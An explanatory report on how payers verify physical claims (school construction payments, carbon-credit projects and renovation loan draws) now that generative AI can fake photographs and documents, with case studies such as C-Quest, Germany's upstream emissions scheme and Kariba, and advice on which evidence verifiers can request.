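# Verifying claims about the physical world when photographs, data and documents can be generated

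## What is being verified and how evidence can be false

Verifying a physical claim means checking it before making a payment that depends on it. The claim might be that a wall stands, that food reached a village, or that carbon stayed in a forest. The payer is seldom there to look. It may be a ministry paying a builder in a distant district, a donor releasing the second half of a grant, or a company buying a carbon credit, which is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, reduced or removed. The payer mostly receives files, such as photographs, satellite images, meter readings or signed reports. Making a convincing false file used to take skill, time or an accomplice. Generative AI, software that produces images, text and data from a written request, has made it much easier.

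In this work, a *claim* is a statement about the physical world on which a payment, credit or approval depends. The *claimant* makes the claim and gains if it succeeds. The *verifier* is the person, firm or system that decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

### From a wall to a payment

For example, a contractor is building a rural school a day's drive from the ministry that is funding it. Under the contract, the ministry pays in stages. The contractor writes that the walls are finished and asks for the progress payment for that stage.

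*Project contractual structure, rights and obligations* (2025), a training module from the Global Infrastructure Anti-Corruption Centre (GIACC), describes the usual payment process. The contractor submits a payment application that lists and values the work and attaches proof: delivery records, photographs, timesheets and quality test certificates. The project engineer, as verifier, checks the application against their own records of quality and measurement, corrects it where they differ, and issues a payment certificate. The ministry then pays the certified sum. This process assumes that the engineer has their own records, but an engineer who has not visited the site can only compare the contractor's documents with one another.

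According to GIACC, an owner who disagrees with the engineer's certificate must normally pay first and dispute it afterwards, although a later certificate can correct an error in an earlier one. Under the World Bank's standard contract for small works, which could be used for a school like this one, an employer who leaves a certified payment unpaid for 84 days commits a fundamental breach. The contract also defines fraud to include any misrepresentation that "knowingly or recklessly" misleads a party for financial benefit. This seems to cover a contractor who forwards a subcontractor's photographs without caring whether they are true.

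A verifier's failure to act can count as approval. *Quality Testing and Defects* (Perry, 2023), from a course on the standard contracts of FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, explains that if the engineer misses an agreed test, the contractor may normally run it alone, and the contract then treats the result as accurate, as if the engineer had been present. Likewise, if the engineer does not answer a request to take over the completed works within 28 days, and the works substantially match the contract, the certificate takes effect anyway. The claimant's own record can therefore become the official one because the verifier was short of time and did not respond.

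### Four ways for evidence to fail

The contractor attaches twelve photographs, delivery notes for blocks and cement, and a laboratory certificate for the strength of the mortar. The file can look right even if the walls are unfinished or not built as the contract requires.

*Fabricated evidence* is a file that records nothing real, or a real record that somebody has altered. The contractor might ask an image generator for a finished block wall under a tin roof, or start from a real photograph of the half-built wall and have the software fill in the missing courses. A certificate from a laboratory that tested nothing is also fabricated evidence, as is a delivery note changed from 400 blocks to 4,000.

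*Staged evidence* is a true record of a scene that somebody arranged for the check. A contractor might finish and paint only the wall that faces the road, photograph it from six positions, and leave the walls at the back of the building waist-high. Or the crew might put up a wall of blocks without mortar for an afternoon. Nobody has altered the files, so examining them for tampering will find nothing.

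*Misplaced evidence* is a true record from a different place or time than the one stated. If a ministry builds many schools from one set of drawings, a contractor who finished one last year already has convincing photographs to submit for another. A photograph of the right wall can also be misplaced in time. If a contractor photographs a wall in March and a storm brings it down in April, the picture is misplaced when the contractor presents it in May as the wall's current state.

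*Insufficient evidence* is a true record that does not establish the claim, and an honest contractor can send it. Every photograph may show the right school on the right day, but a picture of a plastered wall cannot show whether steel bars run through the corners or how much cement went into the mortar. As Perry explained, FIDIC contracts address this by requiring the contractor to notify the engineer when work is ready and before covering it up, so that the engineer can examine it or decline to. A contractor who skips the notice must uncover the work if the engineer asks, and make it good at the contractor's own cost. Some claims are harder to verify than hidden steel because they depend on what would have happened otherwise, which no camera can record.

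Sorting the failures matters because a test for one can be useless against another. Forensic scientists make a similar distinction. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, separates questions of source (where did this trace come from?) from questions of activity (what did somebody do?). Establishing that a camera made the picture answers a question of source, but it doesn't settle whether a crew finished the wall, which is a question of activity.

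### What generative AI makes cheaper

All four failures are older than AI. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators available up to October 2026, points out that staging, editing and misleading captions have long complicated viewers' trust in photographs. The new tools mainly affect fabrication, where they do more than make one picture look real.

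Image generators can produce sets of matching pictures. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps objects and people consistent across outputs. A contractor could give it pictures of the real site and ask for finished walls with the same hill behind them and the same water tank beside the door. Other models can edit one region of a photograph without changing the rest, or repair a visible mistake over several rounds of conversation. Some search the web first to get the landmarks or weather right. Asking for ten angles instead of one used to make a forger do real extra work. Now ten pictures that agree may all have been generated from the same references, so Wu and colleagues treat such agreement as weak corroboration.

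They also make readable text, so the delivery notes and the mortar certificate could be generated too. Robles (2026) reported in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* that an appeals board found a US federal contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents.

The lower cost of faking evidence matters more when the sum at stake is small. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 29 merchants and platform workers about buyers who claim refunds for defective goods. The platforms had assumed that a buyer's photograph reflects the state of the goods, and often refunded without asking for the item back. Buyers can now fake a photograph of mouldy fruit or a cracked screen for almost nothing, while checking a claim can cost more than the product is worth. Progress payments on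 a school are much larger, and a dishonest contractor could have afforded a skilled retoucher twenty years ago. Generative tools probably help such a contractor mainly by removing the need for accomplices who might talk, such as a retoucher or a friend at the laboratory.

Staging takes as much work as it always did, because it requires masons, blocks, paint and an afternoon. Misplacement was already easy, since copying last year's photograph takes a few seconds. AI can help by removing the other school's name from the signboard, but the altered photograph then counts as fabricated. AI doesn't change the problem of insufficient evidence, since a genuine photograph still doesn't show the steel in the corners.

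### How much a photograph is worth

How much the contractor's photographs should change the engineer's opinion depends on how easily a contractor who hadn't finished the walls could have sent the same ones. The philosopher Don Fallis makes the general argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that realistic fakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) repeats the argument with Fallis's comparison to snakes. The coral snake's colouring signals venom, but it is a less reliable sign where there are harmless king snakes that look almost the same. How strongly the pattern indicates venom depends on how probable it is on a venomous snake compared with a harmless one.

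That comparison has a name, the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

To use it, the verifier also needs the *base rate*, the share of all submitted claims that are false. The figures below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of real contractors. In this example, 10% of claims for finished walls are false. Honest contractors send convincing photographs 95% of the time, and a broken phone or bad light prevents the rest. At first, only 5% of dishonest contractors can send convincing photographs.

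Out of 1,000 claims, 900 are true and 855 of those arrive with convincing photographs. Of the 100 false claims, 5 do. The engineer sees 860 convincing applications, 5 of them false, so the chance that any one of them is false drops from 10% to about 0.6%. The likelihood ratio is 19, because convincing photographs accompany 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If 80% of dishonest contractors send convincing photographs, the engineer sees 935 convincing applications, of which 80, or about 8.6%, are false. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, so the photographs barely help the engineer tell true claims from false ones.

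| Dishonest contractors who can send convincing photographs (assumed) | Likelihood ratio | False claims among the convincing ones, per 1,000 submitted | Chance that a convincing claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 5 of 860 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 20 of 875 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 50 of 905 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 80 of 935 | 8.6% |
| 95% | 1 | 95 of 950 | 10% |

The group of applications without convincing photographs changes too. In the 5% case there are 140, of which 95 are false, so poor photographs are a good reason for suspicion. In the 80% case there are 65, of which 45 come from honest contractors. An engineer who still treated poor photographs as a warning sign would mostly be investigating honest people whose phones take bad pictures.

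A ratio of 19 multiplies whatever odds the verifier had before, so odds of 9 to 1 that the walls are finished become 171 to 1. Reading the ratio itself as odds of 19 to 1 that the walls are finished is a mistake the Forensic Science Regulator calls the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. The regulator also asks experts to say when a probability rests on their own experience instead of data, which would apply to most probabilities about contractors.

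*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) supports the direction of the change more than the 80% figure. It found that lay people did no better than chance on evidence photographs from the two strongest generators tested, and that AI models missed most of the harder fakes. The pictures showed things like damaged goods, cars and receipts, one at a time. An engineer who knows how a wall is built and has a series of pictures to compare may do better.

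The 5% is equally doubtful. The ratio's denominator is the chance that a dishonest contractor succeeds by any route, including staging a photograph or borrowing one, and both were possible before AI. If the contractor built an identical school last year and could photograph that instead, the true figure may have been 50% before image generators existed, in which case AI has weakened the evidence less than the table suggests. For the steel in the corners, the ratio was always 1, because contractors send the same picture whether or not they put the steel in. The Forensic Science Regulator advises that a method may be unable to settle an issue like this one, where the ratio is near 1 whatever the examiner observes.

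In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares (2022) answered Fallis with a richer model of animal signals, granting that deepfakes may produce more false positives but arguing that the threat could still be negligible. The risk is small where few people lie. If one claim in a thousand is false, a convincing claim has less than a 0.1% chance of being false, even in the 80% case. The risk is greater with payments, because the sender gains if the claim is accepted, and easy forgery may draw in people who would not otherwise have tried. If the base rate rose from 10% to 20%, the 80% case would leave the engineer with a 17% chance of paying for walls that do not exist. Further evidence can lower that chance if it comes from a different source than the photographs.

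### AI on the verifier's side

Verifiers use the same technology. A vision model can read the twelve photographs and report whether the walls reach the roof beam. Software can measure change between last month's pictures and this month's, or between two satellite passes. A language model can compare documents, for example to check whether the delivery notes add up to enough blocks for the wall area in the drawings. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) notes that the vision models that pick out anomalies in insurance claim images can also fabricate the damage. Reading a picture and judging whether it is genuine are separate tasks, so a model can correctly report a finished wall in a generated photograph and so help the contractor deceive the verifier.

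### The same roles in carbon markets

For carbon credits, the procedure is called *measurement, reporting and verification*, or MRV. The World Bank's *What You Need to Know About the Measurement, Reporting, and Verification* (2022) describes each party's role. The project developer, who is the claimant, starts from a *baseline*, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. The developer then collects data to compare with the baseline, perhaps by reading the meters on home solar units or surveying tree cover, and writes a report. An accredited outside firm, the *validation and verification body* or VVB, checks the report. The standard-setter, whose rules the project follows, certifies the result, a registry issues the credits, and a buyer pays. The cycle can take a year or more. *Digital MRV* uses sensors, satellites and software to shorten it. In Uganda, the World Bank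 was piloting a system to generate emissions reports automatically using data from prepaid electricity meters at over a million connections.

Some regulators also audit the VVBs. According to the World Bank, California's Air Resources Board reviews their work through desk audits every year and field audits of a sample of projects.

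## Carbon credits: what was checked and how false claims passed

The project developer gains most from an inflated carbon claim and also supplies most of the evidence for it. Efficient cookstoves, for example, cut emissions by burning less wood than open fires, so a developer who hands them out can earn credits for the wood that families did not burn. Nobody can photograph unburned wood, so the developer has to calculate the amount from surveys and formulas.

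### From project document to credit

In 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, sued the former chief executive of a large developer of stove projects. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) describes the MRV cycle for such a company. The developer chooses a standard-setter and one of its methodologies, a set of formulas and measuring procedures for one type of project. It then writes a project document with the technical details. A VVB validates this plan and later verifies the results. For stoves, the baseline is the fuel that families would have gone on burning, and monitoring usually means surveying a small number of homes and scaling up the result. The developer typically also signs a statement that its submissions are accurate.

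| Step | Evidence it rests on | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | Description of site and technology, permits, cost and income figures | Developer |
| Baseline | Surveys of old fuel use, past data, assumptions about the future | Developer, using the methodology's formulas |
| Validation | The project document and sometimes a site visit | Developer, plus what the VVB sees for itself |
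| Monitoring | Household surveys, meter readings, satellite images | Developer |
| Verification | The monitoring report, the data behind it and sometimes a site visit | Developer, plus what the VVB sees for itself |
| Issuance | The VVB's report and the developer's signed statement | VVB and developer |

Stripped of its details, the calculation for a stove project is:

credits = stoves installed × share still working × tonnes saved per working stove

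In an illustrative example, a developer has installed 100,000 stoves, each of which saves two tonnes of emissions a year if it works. Surveyors visit 100 homes and find 60 stoves working, so the project earns 120,000 credits. Each sampled home represents 1,000 stoves, so each broken stove in the sample reduces the project's credits by 2,000, worth $10,000 at $5 each. Mending the stove costs far less. If staff mend 30 of the 40 broken stoves before recording the results, the project earns 180,000 credits, although only 30 more families can cook on their stoves.

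A random sample of 100 homes has a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction, which a verifier can allow for. That margin doesn't account for bias from a developer making repairs in the sampled homes before the verifier checks them, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias if the developer can make repairs in those homes too.

### C-Quest: repaired stoves and altered surveys

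US prosecutors allege that C-Quest Capital, which appears in court papers as CQC Impact Investors, falsified surveys of the stoves behind its carbon credits. In October 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against the founder and former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and the head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami (*U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*). According to the indictment, Newcombe decided around 2020 to expand very quickly, and the company came to rely on partners who installed stoves badly, put them in suburbs instead of villages, or claimed stoves they had never installed. Prosecutors say that employees hid these problems from the survey by rebuilding or fixing missing and broken stoves in the sampled homes and reporting them as operational. The CFTC adds that staff reported these stoves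 as working for the whole monitoring period and sometimes left bad results out of the survey.

This is staged evidence. An auditor who visited a sampled home after the repair would have found a real, working stove in the right house.

The second allegation concerns fabricated evidence. Prosecutors say that in August 2021, surveys in Malawi and Zambia indicated about half the emission reductions the company had expected. Newcombe wrote that this was "a disaster for us", and Goswami eventually replied that the only option left was "to 'revise' the survey results". They allegedly agreed on new numbers and found someone outside the company to fill in matching survey forms. For another project, in 2022, the CFTC alleges that Newcombe named a target number of credits per household and that staff altered the data until the formula produced it. The scheme could have come to light through the outsider,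 the emails or the colleagues who knew. A language model could now fill in such forms without an outsider.

C-Quest admitted part of this in a settlement that the CFTC (2024) announced the same day. It acknowledged that it had fraudulently reported false information and so received millions more credits than it was entitled to. It agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and to cancel or retire enough credits to make up for the excess. Its former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, admitted the regulator's findings against him, pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges in the criminal case and is cooperating with the government. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company because it had reported itself, cooperated and dismissed the employees involved. Verra, the largest standard-setter in the voluntary market, where companies buy credits by choice, cancelled five million C-Quest credits (Keating,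 *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*). C-Quest filed for liquidation in February 2025 (Archer, 2025, *Carbon Project Investor C-Quest Hits Ch. 7*).

Newcombe's part remains in dispute. Channel 4 News (2024) quoted a spokesman who said that Newcombe was dying of cancer and was confident that a jury would reject the "false charges". In December 2024 a judge delayed the trial of both men because of Newcombe's treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). In August 2025 the judge turned down a government request to speed up the case (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). The case was still at the hearing stage in the latest report (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health*, 2025).

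People outside the audit process exposed the fraud. In 2023, Channel 4's reporters visited a village in Malawi and spoke to 30 families with C-Quest stoves. Sixteen said they weren't using them, mostly because the stoves had broken. Newcombe replied that the company had visited the same village and found far fewer stoves out of use. One village isn't enough to estimate the rate of disuse across a whole project, but the reporters' figure did not depend on the company's surveyors. A new management team at the company then found the wrongdoing and reported it in 2024. The CFTC also alleges that Newcombe sat on the board of the registry that issued the company's credits.

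### Germany: plants that may not have existed

Investigators of Germany's upstream emission reduction scheme had to ask whether some projects existed at all, whereas C-Quest had at least some stoves. The scheme let fuel suppliers meet part of their legal greenhouse gas quota by paying for emission cuts at oil fields, before the crude reaches a refinery. A typical project captures gas that an oil field would otherwise burn off. Most of the 75 projects were in China.

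The German Environment Agency approved projects based on reports from private inspection firms, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question (Deutscher Bundestag, *Sogenannte Upstream Emission Reduction-Zertifikate*, 2024). In August 2023 the agency received an anonymous tip about one project. Satellite images showed that work on it had begun too early, and the agency deleted the project's certificates. By early 2024 informants had raised doubts about several more projects: whether they existed, whether their coordinates, permits and monitoring reports were correct, whether the same reductions had been counted twice, and whether inspectors could have visited during China's Covid lockdowns.

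These doubts cover both fabricated and misplaced evidence. A monitoring report for a plant that nobody built is fabricated. Evidence is misplaced when its coordinates lead to somebody else's plant, or when a developer presents an old plant as new. Satellite images can expose an old plant, because a plant that already stands in last year's picture can't be new. They revealed another early start in 2024. But in the German Environment Agency's *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*, the agency's president, Dirk Messner, concluded that satellite images and a paper review of the developers' reports are often not enough to uncover abuse.

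The agency made more progress when it asked the owners of 21 projects to authorise inspections. Only five agreed without restriction. Eight of the 21 projects had certificates for 2023 awaiting approval. The owners of seven withdrew their applications after the agency confronted them with inconsistencies and threatened an inspection, and the agency rejected the eighth application. This kept certificates for about 215,000 tonnes off the market. Refusing a visit doesn't prove fraud, since a project owner may not control an oil field that belongs to someone else. But the agency replied that its rules require owners to have that control, so a refusal is a problem even if there was no fraud.

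According to the Deutscher Bundestag document, 45 projects were under suspicion as of November 2024, and the agency was already reversing about a third of them. Berlin prosecutors were investigating 17 managers and employees of inspection firms on suspicion of joint commercial fraud, including whether deception by them had kept the state from claiming deposits that project owners had lodged. The government left the question of criminal guilt to the prosecutors. The opposition members who asked the questions cited a damage estimate of €1.125 billion, which they attributed to the prosecutors. The government replied that the damage could not be calculated from the market value of suspect certificates, many of which the agency could still reclaim or had never issued. The government closed the scheme to new projects in July 2024.

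### Guizhou: permits that nobody could confirm

A project can also fail because of a document unrelated to carbon. Verra requires tree-planting projects to have the government approvals that local law demands. In December 2025 it rejected four such projects in the Chinese province of Guizhou, after a complaint that local authorities might never have authorised them and that the approval papers might be false. Verra found that the VVBs could not confirm that the authorities had approved the projects or that the developer's documents were authentic. *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China*, a post on REDD-Monitor, a blog critical of forest carbon projects, quotes these findings. The projects covered about 130,000 hectares and had issued 4.42 million credits, with buyers including Shell, Apple and Nestlé.

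Verra could not confirm the papers, which falls short of finding that they were forged. It is also unclear whether the trees exist. If the papers are false, they are the simplest kind of fabricated evidence, and a verifier has to check them with the office that supposedly issued them, because closer inspection of the papers would be the wrong test. In a wider review, Verra has told the validation and verification bodies (VVBs) of 35 more Chinese projects, which have issued 14.2 million credits, to check the permits with the authorities. It is also reviewing ten Chinese rice-growing projects with 7.1 million credits, and in March 2025 it suspended the VVBs that had audited them.

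Recovering the credits is harder than rejecting the project. Verra has asked the Guizhou developer to replace the 4.42 million credits, which in practice means buying and cancelling other credits. REDD-Monitor doubts that Verra can force the developer to pay.

### Kariba: a dispute about the baseline

The Kariba project in Zimbabwe earned credits for protecting forest that people would otherwise have cleared. Such a project can be inaccurate even if every image and measurement is genuine. Its credits depend on a subtraction:

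credits = (forest loss expected without the project − forest loss observed) × tonnes of carbon per hectare

In an illustrative case, the baseline predicts that 10,000 hectares of forest would be lost without the project, the project area loses 2,000, and each hectare holds 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The developer earns 3.2 million credits. If only 5,000 hectares would have been lost without the project, the correct number is 1.2 million. Satellite images of the surviving forest are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to verify the credits.

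REDD-Monitor's *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project* reports figures from Verra's 2025 review of the project's carbon accounting. Kariba had generated almost 42 million credits and sold 26.8 million. Verra calls 15,220,520 of the project's credits "excess", and buyers had already used 10.3 million of these to offset emissions. The blog calls the credits "fake", which suggests forgery, but Verra's review did not find any. The size of the surplus is also in doubt, because South Pole, the trading firm that wrote the baseline and sold the credits, had earlier estimated it at 27 million.

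The developer, Carbon Green Investments, rejects the way Verra reached its number. It wrote to Verra that the credits had all passed five separate audits, and asked for the baseline assessment and the data behind it. The request is reasonable, because the developer can't contest a corrected baseline without seeing how the reviewers built it. The five audits are weaker support for its case. An auditor can confirm that the developer followed the methodology, but will approve an inflated number if the methodology allows an inflated prediction. Verra suspended the project in 2023 only after journalists had published investigations. In the Chinese and German cases too, the doubts came from outside the audit.

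### Paperwork that agrees with itself

Auditors could at least check whether a developer's documents agree with one another. Badgley and Chay (2026) of CarbonPlan, a nonprofit that studies climate programmes, did that for 74 Chinese projects that capture methane from pig manure. In *Offset project paperwork should be internally consistent. It's not*, they compared two places where each project had to show that it needed money from credits.

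The cash flow table shows how much extra income would lift the project's return above a set benchmark. The sensitivity analysis shows how far the price of fertiliser, a by-product that the farm sells, would have to rise for the project to pay for itself without credits. Both should imply the same shortfall. In an invented example, a plant costs 10 million yuan and earns 0.8 million a year for 15 years, and the benchmark return is 8%. It needs about 1.17 million a year to reach the benchmark, so it is 0.37 million short. If 0.6 million of its income comes from fertiliser, the price would have to rise by about 61% to close the gap. If the document gives 30% instead, that implies a gap of only 0.18 million, half as large, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

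Badgley and Chay allowed for differences of up to 15% from rounding. The gap was larger in 63% of the projects, and as much as 100% in some. Some projects also reported the same rate of return in two documents that contained different cash flows. Most of the projects dated from after 2022, so old rules don't explain the errors. A separate analysis of the energy that farms save by burning the methane suggested that nearly a third of the credits were for reductions that would have happened anyway.

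Badgley and Chay acknowledge that any one mismatch could be a clerical error, and they do not claim to know how the errors arose. But most of the projects had errors, so it seems likely that the registries and VVBs, whose clients choose and pay them, had not made the comparison.

Checking a project's report against its spreadsheet would now catch many careless developers, but it wouldn't stop a careful forger for long. People introduce mismatches when they copy numbers between files, change a spreadsheet after writing the report, or work in separate teams. A language model that can run a spreadsheet can avoid these mismatches by inventing one set of costs and prices, computing the return and the fertiliser threshold from them, and writing both documents from the same file. The numbers will then match exactly, even if the farm doesn't exist.

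Generated paperwork could even reverse the meaning of a consistency check. If 37% of honest projects have consistent paperwork, as in the CarbonPlan sample, and 95% of fabricated projects with generated paperwork do, the likelihood ratio for consistent paperwork is about 0.4, so consistency would make a claim slightly less believable. This assumes that every project in the sample was honest, which nobody has established, and the effect would fade as honest developers adopted the same software. Badgley and Chay's point that double-checking does not help if the inputs are untrustworthy would still hold. They report that some registries are trying out systems in which developers submit raw data and the registry does the calculation. This would remove copying errors and some opportunities to work backwards from a target, but the raw data would still come from the developer.

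### Digital MRV and what a sensor can show

Digital MRV is meant to improve the inputs by collecting them with instruments, and it uses software to calculate the credits. For cookstoves, the instrument is a stove-use monitor, a small temperature logger fixed to the stove. When the temperature rises and falls again, the software counts a meal. This is better than asking a family how often they cook on the new stove, since people tend to give the answer they think a visitor wants.

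Gold Standard's *Validation and Verification Requirements* (2025), pilot rules from a standard-setter in Geneva, set out how auditors should treat digital monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV) systems. At least one member of the audit team must have proven expertise in digital MRV. The auditor must inspect the site before the first verification to see how the developer installed the equipment. After that it can work remotely, with a visit every three years or when the monitoring arrangements change significantly, unless other Gold Standard rules require one sooner. Between visits, the auditor must repeat the calculations independently, review calibration records and compare the data with other sources. Gold Standard suggests comparing meter readings with invoices or sales records, output with the theoretical maximum, and the main meter with a second one.

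Many devices can also sign their readings with a cryptographic key. If the key stays secret, the signature shows that a particular device produced the reading and that nobody has altered it since, which makes it much harder to type a better number into the database. But it can't show whether the logger is on a stove in a village kitchen or on a hotplate in the developer's workshop, where one employee could fake the cooking of a hundred families. Nor can it show whether the family keeps an open fire burning beside the new stove, which would cancel much of the saving. A signed reading from a gas meter shows that something flowed through the pipe, but another instrument has to measure the methane content to rule out air.

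A signature therefore mainly prevents fabricated evidence, and staging remains possible. Tampering with a heat source takes more effort than editing a spreadsheet, but far less than distributing 100,000 stoves. The C-Quest allegations raise another problem when only a sample of stoves have loggers. Staff who know which homes have loggers can keep those stoves in repair and ignore the rest, and each signed reading will still be true.

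These comparisons help more when the developer does not control the second source. Checking reported output against the theoretical maximum exposes a solar farm that claims more power than its panels can make, but a developer who inflates output by a quarter may stay well below that limit. Someone who tampers with one meter can do the same to a second meter on the same site. Invoices help when an unrelated buyer, such as a power company, pays them and keeps its own copies. The prepaid electricity meters in the World Bank's Ugandan pilot offer similar protection, because faking consumption costs money when someone has to buy the electricity.

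If a developer moves a sensor a month after the first inspection, the next required visit could be almost three years away. A change in the monitoring arrangements should trigger an earlier visit, but the developer is the party most likely to know about it.

### Myanmar: auditing by video call

Some projects can't be visited often, whatever the rules require. One is a cookstove project in Myanmar, which has been in a civil war since the 2021 coup. In February 2026 it became the first project to issue credits under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, which set up a UN-supervised carbon market. South Korea's Climate Change Foundation runs the project, which has issued credits for nearly 650,000 tonnes, mostly to South Korean companies.

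The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that the fighting has at times forced independent auditors to rely on a handful of Zoom interviews. Isa Mulder of the think tank Carbon Market Watch said that cookstove projects in general are "systematically over credited", and that checking whether people use their stoves every day is very difficult even in good conditions. In June, three groups had published a report criticising the project's monitoring and emissions accounting, as Das reported in *First UN carbon credits under Paris Agreement face scrutiny*. They asked the UN to stop issuing further credits for the time being. They also raised objections about human rights and the project's work with a military-led government.

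The foundation replied that it was confident in its local staff's monitoring and that the UN had approved remote audits. But that monitoring is the claimant's own evidence, which an audit is supposed to test. The UN's approval shows that the auditors followed the rules, but not how much they could learn from a remote audit.

A few interviews provide little evidence, even if everyone is honest. Suppose an auditor picks five homes at random and all five families say they use the stove. If only 55% of all families used theirs, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so five interviews can rule out very low use but not the loss of nearly half the claimed savings. Ten unanimous interviews would raise that figure to about 74%. In a conflict zone, the families who can join a video call are probably not a random selection. They need a working phone, a signal and someone to arrange the call,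 and if the project's local staff arrange it, they can choose the homes.

The foundation has no easy alternative, since sending auditors into a war zone to count stoves would put them in danger. The UN could still, for example, credit only the share of stoves that the interviews support, or hold back credits until auditors can visit. Some of the pressure on the project is political. Verra paused its own Myanmar projects in September, citing the country's international standing and sanctions, and several Korean buyers have withdrawn, including the Korea Electric Power Corporation, which cited political risk. A UN spokesperson said that the body supervising the credits takes the concerns seriously and will consider them at a meeting in February.

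## Photographs as proof that work was done

Lenders rarely pay out a whole house renovation loan at the start. The lender and borrower divide the budget into stages, and the lender releases an instalment, called a draw, each time the borrower shows that a stage is complete. On a $150,000 renovation with five equal draws, a borrower who has laid the floors might ask for the third draw of $30,000. The lender can send an inspector or let the borrower photograph the rooms with a phone. A reviewer then compares the photographs with the budget for that stage, decides how much of the work seems finished, and approves all or part of the draw.

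A ministry pays the contractor on a rural school in much the same way, except that the engineer issues a certificate after the photographs are submitted and before the ministry pays. A ministry that approves payment too early gives up its main hold over the contractor, and a lender that does so has a loan secured by a house worth less than its records show. Photographs are popular anyway because borrowers have crews to pay, and a reviewer can approve a draw from photographs in hours, while a site visit might take days to arrange.

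### Finished rooms in ten minutes

Truepic's *AI fraud or authentic draw inspection* demonstrates how little work a false draw request now takes. Truepic, which sells photo verification to lenders and others, started with one real photograph of an unfinished room and used widely available AI tools to add what was missing. According to Truepic, a borrower can do the same with ChatGPT or Gemini, adding hardwood floors, fresh paint, lighting, and even furniture and people. Free apps can then change the date, time and location stored in the file. The whole process takes less than ten minutes and costs almost nothing. Truepic also turned a single photograph into several video walkthroughs, each showing the room at a different stage of completion.

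Truepic profits from alarm about faked images, and it concludes by telling lenders that a draw process without its product has no protection at all. It lets readers guess which of eight sample videos are real but publishes no scores, so the demonstration shows that such fakes are easy to make, but not how often they fool a reviewer. The ten-minute figure is believable, given what image editors can now do. But the example is a single view of one room, and a lender may already have pictures from earlier draws to compare with it.

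Truepic also lists tricks that lenders knew about before AI. Borrowers photographed the same wall or cabinet from several angles, or showed plasterboard on only one wall of a room. Some sent pictures of one completed house for several projects. The reused house pictures are misplaced evidence, and the picture of a single wall is insufficient evidence passed off as a complete record. All of these tricks still work on a reviewer who accepts whatever pictures borrowers send.

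### Few cases so far

Truepic says that AI draw fraud is already happening, mostly unnoticed, but it names no case. News coverage includes no clear example of a court or regulator finding that a builder used generated photographs to collect a stage payment. Some cases may be in court files that reporters haven't read, and a lender that discovers a fake may prefer to settle quietly. The federal contractor mentioned earlier, suspected of using AI in a payment dispute, was accused over financial documents, not photographs of work.

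The closest examples come from property sales. *Preposterous Real Estate Listing Uses AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a derelict cabin in Michigan whose listing opened with an AI image of a handsome cottage. The seller disclosed that the "after" pictures were concepts, but *Most AI-altered listings go undisclosed, California law bans it* (Delozier, 2026) reports that more than 90% of altered listing images carried no visible disclosure. A buyer usually visits a house before paying for it, but a lender may pay out a draw without visiting the site.

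Contractors can also collect money for work they haven't done without the help of deceptive photographs. Free Press Journal's *Nal Jal Scheme* reports that investigators in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh opened a case over a village water project in September 2026. The contractor had allegedly received the full 38.5 million rupees without connecting a tap in any of 740 homes. The accused include three former officials of the department responsible. If officials knowingly approved the payment, better photographs would not have prevented it.

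### What to ask for

A reviewer can check a claim better by specifying what the claimant must photograph than by examining the photographs the claimant chose to send. Five requirements are useful, and each works best against a particular kind of failure.

| Requirement | Failure it mainly counters | How a dishonest claimant can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed viewpoints, the same at every stage | Misplaced, and insufficient where the claimant would show only the best side | Edit last month's picture from the same spot |
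| Wide and close shots of the same place | Insufficient, and misplaced close-ups | Generate both from the same references |
| An object for scale | Insufficient, where size or depth matters | Edit the object, or rest it on a ledge |
| An instruction that the claimant learns only on the day | Misplaced and staged | Generate the new picture quickly |
| Live video that the verifier directs | Fabricated and staged | Feed a false picture into the call, or blame the connection |

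Suppose the engineer for the school marks eight viewpoints on the plan before work begins, covering every side of the building and the inside of each room. The contractor photographs the school from all eight every month. A picture of a school the contractor built last year would show the wrong background, and the contractor can't submit six pictures of one finished wall.

A contractor who has to photograph work from the same spot each month can edit last month's picture instead of taking a new one. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of pictures that match too well, because a person who returns after a month seldom stands in precisely the same place, and the weeds, puddles and shadows will have changed. In October 2026 President Trump posted before-and-after photographs of a White House column, and the "restored" one appeared to be an AI edit. gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo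 to brag about White House restoration work* (2026) reported that the two shots were suspiciously alike in angle and fine detail. Reddit users also noticed that the column had a different number of steps on each side, and that neither number matched the earlier photograph. No payment depended on that picture, but a reviewer of building work could compare photographs in the same way.

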